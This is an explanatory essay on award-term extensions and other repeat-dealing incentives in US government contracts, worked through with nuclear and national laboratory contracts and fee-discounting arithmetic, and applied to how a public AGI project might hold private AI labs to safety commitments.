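# Award-term extensions and repeat dealing as incentives for contractors, and their use on AI labs in a public project

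## What a contractor can earn besides its fee

An award-term extension is extra time on a contract that a contractor earns by meeting a stated standard of performance. It is one of several ways a buyer can reward good work with more work. Looser versions need no contract clause, because the contractor does the present job carefully in the hope that the same customer will hire it again. US agencies have tried award terms for ordinary services, including laundry, grounds maintenance, training and aircraft repair (Edwards 2000, *Award Term*). Some contracts with the private organisations that run the US nuclear weapons laboratories have also included award terms.

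Those laboratories make a good running example because the government relies on contractors there for almost everything. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), an agency within the Department of Energy, maintains the US nuclear stockpile at eight government-owned sites. *National Nuclear Security Administration* (2025), an audit for Congress by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), reports that contractors employed about 59,000 people at the sites in fiscal year 2022, while NNSA had about 1,800 staff. It also reports that NNSA committed about $18 billion to the contracts in fiscal year 2023.

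### The terms, with a weapons laboratory as the example

NNSA hires an outside organisation to run each site under a management and operating contract. The government owns the laboratory or plant, and the contractor manages its daily operations and carries out its programmes. Besides designing or producing weapons, the contractor looks after buildings, grounds and security. GAO found that such support work made up roughly 25 to 50 per cent of contractors' total costs in fiscal year 2015.

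All of these are cost-reimbursement contracts, under which the government repays the contractor's allowable costs. Under the alternative, a fixed-price contract, the contractor agrees to a sum in advance and bears any overrun itself. *FAR Overhaul*, the model text for the US government's rewrite of its purchasing rules (the Federal Acquisition Regulation), permits cost reimbursement only where an agency cannot define the work or estimate its cost well enough to fix a price. Weapons laboratories fit that description, and the amount of work also changes with each year's budget. The contractors draw money directly from federal accounts instead of billing in the usual way, and officials are supposed to review once a year whether the costs were allowable.

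Reimbursing a contractor's costs gives it no profit, so the government also pays it a fee. The parties agree on a fixed fee at the outset, and it does not change with actual costs. An award fee depends on how the government rates the contractor's performance in a period. The Congressional Research Service's *Types of Federal Procurement Contracts* (2026) gives the example of a contract to develop a drone. The contractor receives a base fee of $1 million regardless of performance and can earn up to $10 million more. The agency rates its work "very good", so it earns 80 per cent of the $10 million, for a total fee of $9 million.

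Before each fiscal year, NNSA draws up a plan of what it expects from the site, and after the year ends it writes a report with the rating. Under the general rules in *FAR Overhaul*, the government alone decides the award fee. A contractor whose overall performance falls below satisfactory earns none of it, and the agency may not carry any unearned fee over to a later period.

The base period is the contract's initial term. Since the early 2000s, NNSA's base periods have generally lasted five years. An option is additional time that the government may take up or decline. NNSA's options typically run for one or two years each and can extend the contract to ten years in total. When the contract runs out, the agency can hold a recompetition, which opens it to new bids, and the incumbent may lose the site. Several NNSA contracts have also offered award term, so a good annual rating could earn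 the contractor extra time as well as money.

### Why a buyer looks past the fee

Fees have a disappointing record of controlling contractors' costs in the research Edwards collects. In 1964 the Harvard economist Frederic Scherer concluded that formula-based profit incentives in weapons contracts were too weak to force out inefficiencies that companies wanted to keep. Four years later Irving Fisher of the Rand Corporation examined Air Force contracts that had come in under their target cost. His evidence suggested that the targets had gone up and cost control had not improved. In 1987 GAO, then called the General Accounting Office, studied 573 fixed-price incentive contracts. In these contracts the government and the contractor share any overrun or saving in a set ratio, so a contractor with a larger share should try harder to control costs. GAO found no relationship between the contractor's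 share and whether the final price met the target.

One explanation is that the fee is only a small part of what the contractor wants. Edwards quotes a later summary, by the Harvard professor J. Ronald Fox, of a 1968 study by the Logistics Management Institute. The study found that contractors rarely try to maximize profit on a single contract. They care more about expanding the company, winning future business, their reputation, and benefits to their non-defence work. They also want to keep skilled staff and have enough work to cover fixed costs. Edwards thought the award term promising because more time on a contract serves several of these aims at once.

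The studies tested formulas for controlling cost, mostly in military purchasing between the 1960s and the 1980s, so they provide little evidence about award fees that officials grade by judgement. Their finding that money failed to change costs also doesn't establish that a longer contract would change conduct. Some researchers, including Scherer, considered performance bonuses redundant because most firms already had enough reason to deliver good quality. If part of that reason was the hope of future orders, an award-term clause might add little to the incentive firms already had. Edwards himself called the award term an interesting experiment and thought it was too soon to judge it.

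The other reason to look past the fee is that much of what a buyer cares about does not fit into a formula. *FAR Overhaul* gives missile range, aircraft speed and engine thrust as examples of characteristics that an agency can tie to profit. Safety has no comparable measure. An agency can count accidents, but at a laboratory that handles nuclear material it would much rather know whether staff report near misses, or whether a manager lets a team stop to investigate an odd reading when the schedule is tight. Economists call quality unverifiable when the buyer can see how good the work is but could not prove it to a court.

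Award fees partly address this difficulty. The rules reserve them for work too complex or uncertain for preset targets, and they leave the grading to officials. But an award-fee plan has to state its objectives in terms of cost, schedule and technical performance, so safety has to fit under one of those headings. The rule against paying an award fee for unsatisfactory work applies to the three taken together, so good progress on the schedule could make up for a poor year on safety. The agency can write its plan to prevent this, and the rules encourage it to do so by calling for at least minimum acceptable performance in every area.

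Deciding whether to extend a contract takes the same kind of judgement, by the same kind of official, as deciding a fee. Replacing the fee with an extension changes the size and nature of the contractor's loss when the rating is bad, but it doesn't make safety easier to see.

Long contracts also depend on unwritten understandings. The economist Bruce Lyons, whom Edwards quotes, observed that it is often impossible in practice to specify every detail, predict every contingency and verify every breach in court. The parties fill the gaps as they go, through formal changes to the contract and daily cooperation. A relational contract is an unwritten understanding that both sides keep because they value their future dealings, not because a court would enforce it. It holds only while those dealings are worth more to each side than what it could gain immediately by breaking its word.

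### Three routes from present conduct to future business

A private customer can keep buying from a supplier that does good work at a fair price, without a written agreement to do so. A US government agency has less freedom because, as Edwards explains, the Competition in Contracting Act requires it to hold a full and open competition for each new purchase unless it can justify an exception. An agency that wants to reward good work with more work has three ways to do so within the rules.

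**Time by rule.** An award term, which the Air Force first used in 1997, gives the contractor a legal right to an extension if it meets criteria in the contract and the conditions in the clause hold (usually that the government still needs the service and has the money). The government must then either extend the contract or terminate it. Edwards warns that agencies have often used the name for a weaker arrangement, in which good performance earns the contractor only an additional option. The government may decline an option, so the contractor has no right to the extra time.

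**Time at the buyer's discretion.** The government promises no work beyond the base period and decides later whether to exercise an option or hold a new competition. Under the general rules in *FAR Overhaul*, an official who wants to exercise an option must confirm that the agency still needs the work, has funds for it, and would pay a fair and reasonable price. The contractor's performance must also have been acceptable, and a satisfactory rating is enough. An excellent contractor has no stronger claim under the rules than an adequate one, although officials are free to treat them differently. The law firm Holland & Knight (2025) notes that the rewritten rules drop the default five-year limit on option periods, so this discretion can now extend further into the future unless an agency has set its own limit. For research and development services, agencies follow their own regulations on options.

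Management and operating contracts have their own rules. Officials must review each one at least every five years and consider whether performance or cost could be meaningfully improved. They should also consider how changing contractors would affect safety and national defence, and whether qualified bidders are likely to come forward. *FAR Overhaul* bases the rule on the premise that the government "often has limited ability to create competition or replace a contractor" at such sites. GAO reported in 2016 that these contracts came up for competition less often than other federal contracts, and Department of Energy officials told it that few companies could do the work. NNSA has also extended some contracts without competition while it prepared to hold one, in some cases because it lacked the capacity to run the competition on time. An incumbent that gains a year this way can't tell from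 the extension whether its performance mattered.

**The government also rates contractors' performance** and keeps the ratings for later use. Under *42.1501 General*, the Federal Acquisition Regulation's provision on these ratings, they are relevant whenever an agency chooses among bidders. They cover workmanship, cost control, keeping to schedule, and whether the contractor behaved reasonably and cooperatively. According to the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys common goods and services for the whole government, agencies are also to use performance information throughout a purchase under the overhaul, not only when they pick a winner. Because the ratings count in bids for other work, they can matter even to a company that has no hope of keeping its present contract, though they matter little to one that does not plan to bid again.

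The routes differ most in how far the government commits itself in advance. With an award term, the contractor knows what it must do and what it will get, but the agency may owe an extension to a company it has since come to distrust. An agency that keeps its discretion avoids that problem, but the contractor then has to guess whether good conduct will count when the agency decides.

### Private AI labs as contractors

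A government could use the same tools on the companies that develop the most advanced AI. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) examines a scenario in which the US government brings the development of artificial general intelligence (AI that matches or exceeds human ability in every cognitive field) into a single project under its direct control. Such a project could take several forms. Suppose it hires private labs, repays what they spend on training and testing models, and adds a fee. Each lab is hired for a base period of a few years, after which the project can keep it, by any of the three routes, or replace it. In return, the lab agrees to do things that are hard to specify and check, such as reporting a dangerous capability promptly, or halting a training run when a test result looks alarming even though a deadline is close.

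US purchasing rules would allow this. An executive order of April 2026 requires agency heads to justify in writing most contracts that are not fixed-price, above a threshold of $10 million at most civilian agencies and $100 million at the Department of Defense. *FAR Overhaul* exempts research and development contracts from that requirement. But agencies cannot use cost reimbursement to buy commercial products and services, so an agency that only bought access to a model already on the market would normally pay a fixed price. Much of the comparison with the weapons laboratories would then no longer apply.

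Some of a lab's undertakings could become formal duties. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes reports at regular intervals and at set increases in computing power, a right for junior technical staff to trigger a pause, and a safety case (a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to proceed) before each new stage of development. Duties like these would let the government demand more of what it wants, but not everything, because an engineer with the right to pause a training run may still choose not to if she expects her managers to hold it against her.

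The prospect of staying in the project or losing its place might do more than fees to hold a lab to its promises when it would gain from breaking them. For that to work, the lab would have to want the work for more than the fee, believe that the government could manage without it, and expect the government to base its decision on safety. A project in a hurry might well keep the lab that delivers fastest, and then the fear of losing its place would push a lab to take more risks.

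## How an award-term clause works

Thomas Jordan, a senior civilian employee of the US Air Force, thought up the award term while working at Kelly Air Force Base. The Air Force first used it in October 1997, in a contract with the McDonnell Douglas Corporation for simulation services for the F-15C fighter. Edwards reports that the base period was seven years and that the company could extend it to fifteen by performing excellently. The design kept the award fee's rating periods and judging officials but rewarded the contractor with additional contract time instead of money.

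Other agencies soon followed. In *The Award Term Incentive*, Edwards (2002) searched the government's public notices for fiscal year 2001 and found 49 planned purchases that mentioned an award term. The Air Force, Army and Navy accounted for 32 of them. Nearly all were for services, from cleaning and catering to support for strategic arms reduction in Russia, though the Treasury wanted to buy Customs Service uniforms this way. The most common design had one base year, four option years and up to five more years that the contractor could earn, for a maximum of ten. Eleven of the planned contracts had a maximum of eight years, and one could run for twenty.

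Edwards worked from announcements and some of the accompanying bid documents, so he could not confirm what the signed contracts contained or whether contractors did better work under them. He called the award term an unproven idea and advised professionals to be sceptical of success stories. Award-term contracts have also remained hard to count. NASA (2016) noted that the US federal procurement database does not track them. A survey of its own purchasing offices found ten.

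### A right to the time, or one more option

Edwards suggested calling the weaker clauses, under which good work earns only another option, "award options" to distinguish them from true award terms. By that definition, NASA's award term is an award option. When NASA adopted a standard clause, which said that the contracting officer (the official who signs for the government) "may" extend the contract, a commenter asked whether the officer had to extend it if none of the listed grounds for refusal applied. NASA (2017) replied that the decision was discretionary, and that the officer could decline to grant the time "for a variety of reasons" even if the contractor met every requirement.

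The Environmental Protection Agency's rule, *1516.401-70 Award term incentives*, gives the contractor even less assurance of an extension. The agency may cancel an extension because its own contracting officer never started it, even if the contractor performed well.

These clauses still set a higher standard than ordinary options. A satisfactory rating is enough for an option, but both agencies require performance above the acceptable level for an award term. The Environmental Protection Agency makes an exception if it can document that better service is beyond the contractor's capability or control. Despite the higher standard, an award term is hardly a firmer promise than an option.

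### From the plan to the extra year

The process starts with an award-term plan, which the agency attaches to the contract. Under NASA's rule, *1816.405-277 Award term*, the plan must name the officials involved and describe each factor they will rate, with its weight or scoring range. It must also give the overall rating the contractor needs, the number of extensions the contractor can earn, and the evaluation dates. NASA may change the plan without the contractor's consent, but its standard clause requires it to consult the contractor and make the change before an evaluation period begins. The Education Department's rule, *Subpart 3416.4—Incentive Contracts*, requires both sides to agree to any change.

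The plans in Edwards's survey ranged from six pages to 51. An Air Force plan for repairing buildings gave quality 30 per cent of the total, responsiveness 25 per cent, cost and schedule management 25 per cent, and business relations 20 per cent, but it defined none of these terms. An Army plan for engineering support rated the contractor's "ability" to keep staff and complete its orders, but set no standard for how well it had to do so. Edwards objected that a contractor may be able to do these things without actually doing them. At the other extreme, a plan for administrative support had 188 criteria with standards. For an equipment inventory, "excellent" meant covering 15 per cent of the equipment each quarter and recording 99 per cent of items accurately, while "satisfactory" meant 12.5 per cent and 97 per cent.

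A contractor working under the vague plans has to guess what will earn it another year. Under the detailed plan it knows exactly, but it focuses on what an inspector can count. Under the vague plans, it would be easy to overlook whether staff feel free to report a near miss, but this would also be hard to write into the detailed plan.

Once the plan is in force, officials watch the work for an evaluation period, usually a year. Under an Air Force clause that Edwards reproduces, they also give the contractor interim feedback every six months. When the period ends, the contractor has seven days to submit a self-assessment of no more than ten pages. An award-term board then reviews the evidence and advises a term-determining official, who decides whether the contractor has earned more time. If it has, the contracting officer modifies the contract to move its end date. NASA has 120 days after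 the evaluation period to tell the contractor the result, and a contractor that did not earn more time has 15 days to request a review.

The contractor may wait years to use the time it has earned. In the ten-year design most common in the survey, earned extensions began only after the last option year, so excellent work in the first year brought a reward in the sixth. At the Education Department, an earned period instead comes directly after the period in which the contractor earned it, and any remaining option periods start later.

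Even after a contractor has earned an extension, NASA can cancel it without paying compensation if the need for the service or the money for it disappears before the extension begins. NASA contrasted this with conventional incentives, for which an agency reserves funds in the current performance period. An award term needs no such reserve, so it is cheap for the agency to offer, but the contractor can lose an already earned year in a later budget.

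### Brookhaven's clause

Brookhaven National Laboratory is a Department of Energy research laboratory in New York State that is not part of the nuclear weapons complex. *Section F.2* of its contract sets a base term of five years and lets the contractor earn up to fifteen more, twelve months at a time, with no option years in between.

Each year the Department gives the contractor one overall score for science and technology and another for management and operations. To qualify for an extension, the contractor needs an overall score of at least 3.5 for science and 3.1 for operations. It must also score at least 3.1 on each science goal and 2.8 on each operations goal. In the first evaluation period, which ended in September 2015, overall scores of 3.1 in both areas were enough.

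To earn an extension, the contractor needs good scores and must also meet any further award-term criteria in that year's performance plan. The Department can change the plan unilaterally before the year begins. One official then decides whether the contractor has earned the extension. The scores come from the official who determines the fee, who may be the same person. A contractor with a bad rating can therefore lose both fee and contract time, which makes it hard to tell afterwards which loss it cared about.

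The clause also works as a rolling contract, which a little arithmetic makes clear. Suppose that every evaluation covers one full year and that the contractor has not yet reached the fifteen-year cap. After *n* years in which it has failed to earn an extension *f* times, it has earned *n* − *f* extensions, and the contract will last 5 + *n* − *f* years from its start. Since *n* years have already passed, the time left is:

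5 + *n* − *f* − *n* = 5 − *f* years

A contractor that earns every extension therefore always has five years left on its contract, and each failure to earn one shortens that by a year. After a third failure it can earn no more extensions and has two years left, whether that failure comes in the third year or the twelfth.

The first two failures don't necessarily shorten the contract. The contractor has an evaluation every year and needs fifteen successes to reach the cap, so it can fail twice and still get there after seventeen years. But each failure leaves it less protected, because it is then closer to the limit of three. Once the contractor has earned all fifteen years, it can still lose time but can't gain any more.

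The Department may also take back up to three years of earned time if the contractor has a significant breakdown in its management controls or commits a "first degree" performance failure under the contract's rules on fees. For example, a contractor that has earned an extension in each of its first five years has five years left. If it has a serious accident in the sixth year, fails to earn that year's extension and forfeits three earned years, it will end the year with one year left instead of the five it would have had without the accident.

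The Department owes no compensation for time that the contractor fails to earn or forfeits, and extensions still depend on the usual conditions of continuing need and available funds. The Department can also require the contractor to accept contract changes that add new departmental policies or clauses before it receives an extension it has earned. This power is valuable over twenty years. A government that signed such a contract with an AI lab could use it to add safety rules that nobody had thought of at the start, with the next extension as the lab's incentive to accept them.

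### Minimum scores and weighted averages

Brookhaven's minimum score for each goal prevents a contractor from making up for a poor score on one goal with high scores on the others. Suppose that the overall operations score is an average of four equally weighted goals, one of them safety, and that the contractor scores 2.4 on safety and 3.4 on the other three. Its average is 3.15, which is above the required 3.1, so it would earn the extension on the average alone. With a minimum of 2.8 for each goal, it would not. If safety carried only a tenth of the weight, the contractor could score 1.0 on safety and still meet the required average by scoring 3.4 on everything else.

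The minimum protects safety only if safety is a separate goal. If the agency combines it in one goal with, say, security and building upkeep, good marks for upkeep can offset a poor safety record before the minimum applies.

Fermilab, a Department of Energy physics laboratory near Chicago, had similar minimums until October 2025. The contractor, Fermi Forward Discovery Group, took over the laboratory in January 2025 on a contract whose base term ends in December 2029. The award-term clause originally required at least a B+ on each science goal and a B− on each operations goal, in addition to overall grades of A− for science and B+ for operations. The Department of Energy's *Amendment of Solicitation/Modification of Contract* (2025) deleted the requirement for individual goals and kept the overall grades. Its table of changes gives no reason for the deletion.

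The minimums had never affected a decision, because they applied only to evaluations after the contractor's first three, and the third ends in September 2027. The Department could still bring a minimum back through the annual performance plan, since the contractor must meet any award-term criteria set there. But a minimum that officials choose each year is weaker than one written into the clause, because they can leave it out when they expect the contractor to miss it.

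Fermilab's clause is stricter than Brookhaven's in another respect. The contractor's first extension is for 36 months and depends on all of its first three evaluations. It needs at least a B+ for both science and operations in the first, then at least an A− for science and a B+ for operations in each of the next two. If it misses any of these grades, it loses all 36 months and can never earn another extension. In September 2027 the contractor will therefore have either a little over five years left, or a little over two with no way to add more. A contractor at Brookhaven with one bad year in its first three would lose one year of remaining time and carry on.

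A public AI project would have to make the same choice about minimum scores if it rated a lab's technical progress and its safety work together.

### Clauses that shorten the contract

At Brookhaven and Fermilab, the contractor can lose time that it has earned, but the award-term clause does not shorten the five-year base term. The Education Department goes further, defining award-term contracting to include both extending the term for superior performance and reducing it for "substandard or poor performance". A contractor that only meets the terms of the contract earns no extension. The Department's rule requires both sides to sign a modification for a reduction as well as for an extension, so the Department apparently needs the contractor's signature to shorten the term.

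Under the Air Force clause in Edwards's survey, the contract started at five years and could grow to ten or shrink to three. An excellent rating earned the contractor an extension, an acceptable one changed nothing, and an unacceptable one shortened the contract by a year. If the contractor's work was unacceptable in both of the first two years, the Air Force would start looking for a replacement in the third. A clause from the Department of Health and Human Services allowed the term to be cut to as little as one year.

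Edwards noticed that the Air Force clause dealt badly with a contractor whose work varied from year to year. The table below follows his worked example, with each extension assumed to last one year.

| Year | Rating | Change to the contract | Total length afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Excellent | One year added | 6 years |
| 2 | Excellent | One year added | 7 years |
| 3 | Unacceptable | One year removed | 6 years |
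| 4 | Excellent | One year added | 7 years |
| 5 | Unacceptable | One year removed | 6 years |

The contractor has just finished an unacceptable fifth year, its second unacceptable year in three, yet it is entitled to a sixth. The clause barred the contractor from using later excellent work to recover lost time, but Edwards treats the excellent fourth year as earning a new extension. The problem comes from adding up good and bad years without regard to when they occurred. A buyer deciding afresh at the end of the fifth year would probably give more weight to recent performance.

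Edwards's remedy was to let the government cancel all of a contractor's award terms, at no cost, if the contractor's performance was inconsistent. NASA later adopted a similar rule, under which the contracting officer may cancel any earned extensions that have not yet begun if the contractor fails to earn one in a later year. In Edwards's example, NASA could have cancelled both outstanding years after the third year, or waited and cancelled the sixth year when the fifth went badly.

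This power can weaken the incentive, because a contractor that expects to lose its earned years at the first lapse has less reason to work for them. Edwards warned in 2000 that an agency needs enough ways out to avoid being trapped in a bad relationship, but that too many might undermine the incentive. A NASA contractor can lose all its accumulated time after a single year of merely acceptable work, while Brookhaven's contractor forfeits earned years only after a grave failure, and then no more than three.

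### Competition, prices and disputes

A US agency must normally open each purchase to competition, so it can extend a contract without a new competition only if the original competition covered the extension. For options, GAO has long required the agency to tell bidders about the options and the contract's maximum length, ask for a price for each option, and consider those prices when choosing the winner. Edwards expected GAO to require the same for award terms. NASA and the Education Department now do so in their own rules.

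Pricing an extension in advance is difficult when the work may be ten or fifteen years away, and Edwards called it the most daunting challenge in using award terms. The parties cannot simply agree on a new price later, because GAO has treated the renegotiation of option prices as a purchase without competition, which an agency must justify separately. Edwards expected the same objection to renegotiated award-term prices. A clause that adjusts prices by a formula, tied to wages or material prices for example, avoids the objection but does not cover everything that can change. He also suggested agreeing at the start on a ceiling price, which could be lowered later on terms set out in the contract.

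One agency in his survey used a cruder solution. An earned extension went ahead only if both sides signed a modification accepting the original price at least eight months before it began, and neither was obliged to sign. The agency would not consider revising the price except for changes required by law. Edwards criticised the agency for a lack of imagination, since its only response to a disagreement was to end the relationship. The provision also let either side refuse an extension that the contractor had supposedly earned.

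Cost reimbursement eases the problem, because the parties only have to agree in advance on how to calculate the fee. It would also help in an AI project, since a lab could hardly quote a fixed price today for training a model eight years from now.

Contractors may dispute their ratings, but the agency would like its judgement to be final. The clause from the Department of Health and Human Services stated that neither the contract's disputes procedure nor any court could review a decision on an award term. Edwards found this surprising and thought that a 1997 appeals court decision, *Burnside-Ott Aviation Training Center v. Dalton*, almost certainly nullified the provision. The Education Department's rule gives the government sole authority over the ratings and points but does not bar challenges to them.

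A possible challenge matters most where quality cannot be verified. An official who believes, from conversations and impressions alone, that a laboratory's safety culture is getting worse may hesitate to take away a year of work if a judge might ask for evidence. The Air Force clause described the process as subjective and relied on written records and the board's analysis to keep it fair. This helps an agency defend its decisions, but it also favours aspects of performance that leave a written record.

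The contractor may not want the extension. Its costs may have risen above the agreed price, or it may have found better business elsewhere. Edwards argued that fairness called for letting it decline, with enough notice for the government to find a replacement. One clause in his survey offered three-year extensions and let the contractor refuse one by writing to the agency at least a year before it was due to begin. Under the Education Department's rule, a contractor that declines an extension loses the chance to earn any more. Brookhaven's clause gives the contractor no express right to refuse, but the Department of Energy needs the contractor's signature for new policy terms, so the contractor has some say over the conditions on which it stays.

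Extensions give other companies fewer chances to bid. Edwards worried that wide use of award terms could close parts of the services market for ten to twenty years at a time, and he doubted that this would serve taxpayers. A commenter on NASA's rule similarly objected that longer contracts would limit competition, narrow the range of solutions and raise prices. NASA answered that its officials must consider the stability of the market and likely changes in technology before they use an award term. Because AI changes so fast, those considerations would weigh against a very long term, even for a good incumbent.

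### Award terms in the rewritten purchasing rules

When Edwards first described the award term in 2000, government-wide purchasing rules did not mention it, and they still don't. The section on incentives in *FAR Overhaul* covers award fees and incentives for cost, technical performance and delivery, but not awards of extra time. A more general provision lets agencies use contract types that the rules do not describe, as long as they follow their own procedures and no law or regulation expressly forbids it. Agencies can therefore still use award terms, but each has to supply the details.

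The council that writes the Federal Acquisition Regulation released the new text on contract types on 30 September 2025, according to *FAR Overhaul New Model Deviation Text for Parts 15, 16, 22, 23* (2025). Agencies have been adopting it through class deviations, which are temporary departures from the old regulation. NASA (2025) did so in December, and its version still lists a section on award terms, under a new number. The Department of Defense's *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 16* made the change effective from 16 March 2026. The overhaul also directs agencies to remove from their own rules anything that does not rest on a statute or executive order, which could lead smaller users such as the Education Department to drop their award-term provisions. Nothing has changed so far for the national laboratories. The Department of Energy kept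 the award term when it revised Fermilab's contract a month after the new text came out.

Long contracts may become easier to arrange now that the overhaul has dropped the default five-year limit on option periods. The law firm Schwabe's *FAR Council Finalizes Revisions to Parts 3, 17, 27 and 45* reports that the section containing this limit has moved to a companion guide of best practices. However, NASA's award-term rule refers to a five-year limit in NASA's own regulations, which the change to the general rules does not by itself remove. Holland & Knight points out that multi-year contracts, which cover more than one year of work without an option for each later year, also still cannot run for more than five years. An agency that wants a longer relationship would still have to add options or award terms.

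These changes are not yet permanent. Redstone GCI's *Revolutionary FAR Overhaul Changes Are Out for Public Comments* (2026) reports that the council published four proposed rules on 23 June 2026 to put the overhaul through formal rulemaking, with comments due a month later. In the meantime, an agency that wanted to offer an AI lab an award term would have to write its own procedures or borrow another agency's. It would also have to choose between a clause like Brookhaven's, under which the lab would know how many years it had left, and one like NASA's, under which an official could still refuse the extension.

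## What an extension is worth to a contractor

At Brookhaven, the contractor can lose both fee and contract time after a bad year, and both losses can be put in dollars. Brookhaven National Laboratory's *Section B.3* (2025) gives the maximum fee as $6.9 million for each full year from January 2015 to January 2025, and $7.5 million a year since then. The base fee is zero, so the whole amount depends on the Department of Energy's rating. An extension adds another year of fee at the end of the contract, so its value today depends on how far away that year is.

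### The value of one more year

Money that arrives later is worth less, because the contractor could have invested it in the meantime. The present value of a payment that arrives in *t* years is the payment divided by (1 + *r*)^*t*, where *r* is the yearly discount rate. The examples below assume a rate of 8 per cent, which does not come from the contract. They also assume that the fee stays at $6.9 million, that the contractor earns all of it, and that each year's fee arrives at the end of the year.

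A contractor that has earned every extension so far has five years left after each evaluation. The extension it earns this year therefore adds a year whose fee arrives five years after this year's fee:

$6.9 million ÷ 1.08⁵ = $6.9 million ÷ 1.469 ≈ $4.7 million

The extension is worth about two-thirds of the $6.9 million fee at risk this year. With the current fee of $7.5 million, it is worth $5.1 million, and the proportion is the same.

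A lower discount rate narrows the gap but cannot close it while the fee stays flat. At a discount rate of 8 per cent, the fee would have to grow by 8 per cent a year for the extra year to be worth as much as the present one. Brookhaven's fee did not change for ten years and then rose by less than 9 per cent in total. Fees grow faster at the Oak Ridge Institute for Science and Education (ORISE), another Department of Energy institution whose contract has an award term. ORISE's *Section B* shows the available award fee rising from $5.7 million in fiscal year 2020 to $6.9 million in 2025. Discounted at 8 per cent, the 2025 fee would have been worth about 82 per cent of the 2020 fee to a contractor in 2020.

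The $4.7 million figure also holds only if the extension makes the contract longer. If the contractor still reaches the twenty-year maximum after a first failure, the failure does not reduce its later fees.

If a contractor gains only fee by staying on, then one year of award term is a weaker incentive than one year of fee. But a contractor rarely stands to lose the whole fee. Government Executive's *Payouts to NASA contractors questioned* (2007) reports GAO's finding that NASA's award fees averaged 90 per cent of the maximum, and that some companies that missed their cost and schedule targets received excessive payments. Suppose that Brookhaven's contractor usually earns 90 per cent but earns 80 per cent in a mediocre year. It loses $690,000 in fee. If the same rating falls just short of the score for an extension, it also loses an extra year worth about $4.2 million (90 per cent of $4.7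 million).

An extension can be a stronger incentive than a fee that rises with the rating when a contractor is close to the score required for the extension. A contractor that is well above that score, or already knows it will fall short, gains no extra time by doing slightly better, but the fee still rewards the improvement.

### Losses that add up

Under the Brookhaven clause, a contractor has the most money at stake once it has failed twice, because a third failure ends its eligibility for extensions. Suppose it misses two extensions in its first seven years and earns the other five, so that its contract runs for ten years. It can still stay for the full twenty if it earns the extension for year eight and every later one. Missing the extension for year eight would end the contract after year ten, and the contractor would lose its fee for years eleven to twenty.

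At 8 per cent, ten yearly payments of $1 are worth $6.71 one year before the first of them arrives, which in this case is the end of year ten. Multiplying by 0.857 discounts that value by two more years, to the end of year eight, when the contractor fails:

$6.9 million × 6.71 × 0.857 ≈ $39.7 million

The loss is nearly six times the annual fee, or $43.1 million if the fee is $7.5 million. It also depends more on the discount rate than the value of a single extension does, because some of the lost fee is twelve years away.

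| Discount rate | One extra year, no earlier failures | Third failure in year eight |
|---|---|---|
| 3 per cent | $6.0 million | $55 million |
| 8 per cent | $4.7 million | $40 million |
| 12 per cent | $3.9 million | $31 million |

These figures overstate the expected loss, because they assume that a contractor with two failures in seven years would otherwise earn ten extensions in a row. A third failure would end the run, so a later year adds to the loss only if the contractor would have earned every extension up to that point. If the contractor has a 90 per cent chance of earning each extension, the expected loss from failing in year eight falls to about $28 million. If its chance is only five in seven, in line with its record, the loss falls to about $16 million, which is still more than twice the annual fee.

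A serious accident can have a similar effect even if the contractor has never missed an extension. In the earlier example, an accident in the sixth year left the contractor with one year on its contract at the end of that year instead of five. Losing those four years costs it about $21 million, or less if it earns some of them back.

A first lapse therefore costs Brookhaven's contractor little in fee, and a third costs it far more. Under Fermilab's clause, the large loss comes in the first three evaluations.

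Brookhaven's contractor may have accepted a lower fee in exchange for the award term. *Science Introduces Award-Term Incentives in BNL Procurement* (Schneider and Jacobson, 2014) reported that the Department of Energy was adding the award term to the contract while slightly reducing the available fee. The fee under the earlier contract was $1.85 million from October 2007 to 4 January 2008, according to the Department of Energy's *Modification No. M120*. The award-term contract offered $1.725 million for the same period in 2019–20, about 7 per cent less. If the reduction was in exchange for the award term, the contractor gave up about half a million dollars a year for it. But the two figures are twelve years apart, and the difference may have had nothing to do with the extensions.

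### What staying on brings besides the fee

Even modest benefits beyond the fee would change the comparison. If the contractor gained another $3.2 million in such benefits from every year at Brookhaven, an extra year would be worth $10.1 million when it came, or $6.9 million today, as much as the current year's entire fee.

Benefits of that size are plausible because the fee is small relative to the cost of the work. At ORISE, it is less than 2 per cent of estimated yearly costs of $327 million to $393 million. Margins are this thin partly because cost reimbursement leaves the contractor with little financial risk. *Survey of DoD Profit Policy and Further Analysis of the Estimation Theory* (Boll, 1999) reports that the Department of Defense's profit guidelines normally allowed 3 per cent for the risk of a firm fixed price but only 0.5 per cent for that of cost reimbursement with a fixed fee,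 before adding profit for factors such as technical difficulty.

Some of the best evidence on what contractors wanted instead comes from *Federal Procurement*, a survey by Hunt, Rubin and Perry published by NASA. They received answers from 27 companies, mostly in aerospace and electronics, including four of the Defense Department's five largest contractors. Half the companies had been selling to the government since before 1950. Hunt, Rubin and Perry asked for each company's official position, certified by someone at about the level of vice-president.

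Of the 23 companies that answered a question about resources, 21 said contract incentives had little or no effect on how they allocated them. The survey also asked companies to rate the importance of nine goals for a contract. Eighteen of 25 considered it essential that the contract foster good work, while only four said the same of a high profit, which ranked seventh. The companies were describing their own motives, and few would tell a researcher that they put profit before quality. The answer about resources is harder to dismiss, because a company would not look bad for admitting that it responds to an incentive its customer designed.

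**Follow-on sales.** One large aerospace and electronics company said its strongest motive was to build a product that worked the first time, in front of television cameras. A failure could damage its future defence sales and the image of its commercial products. It said no cost incentive would stop it from spending what success required. Hunt and colleagues also found that companies hoping for follow-on work sometimes felt obliged to accept contracts they thought undesirable, such as fixed-price contracts for development.

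Researchers can estimate what later contracts are worth to companies from share prices, without asking the companies. Rogerson (1989), in *Profit Regulation of Defense Contractors and Prizes for Innovation*, argued that defence procurement has to reward innovation with prizes, which are production contracts that pay more than the return investors require. He used stock-market data to estimate the prizes on twelve major aerospace projects and found that they were large.

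The method compares a company's share price before and after the government announces the winner. If investors give a company an even chance of winning a contract that would add $100 million to its value, its shares already reflect $50 million of that, so a win raises its value by only the other $50 million. The price change therefore understates what the contract is worth to the company, and by more if the result leaks early. Boll applied the method to four missile programmes (Tomahawk, HARM, Harpoon and Sparrow) but had too few contests to reach a firm conclusion.

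Rogerson's prizes suggest that much of a contractor's profit comes from later contracts, which it can lose by doing badly on the present one. Because the prizes consist of profit, they are not evidence that contractors care about anything but money. The contractor at a research laboratory has no production run to follow its work, so the size of prizes in aerospace is little help in estimating the value of another year at Brookhaven.

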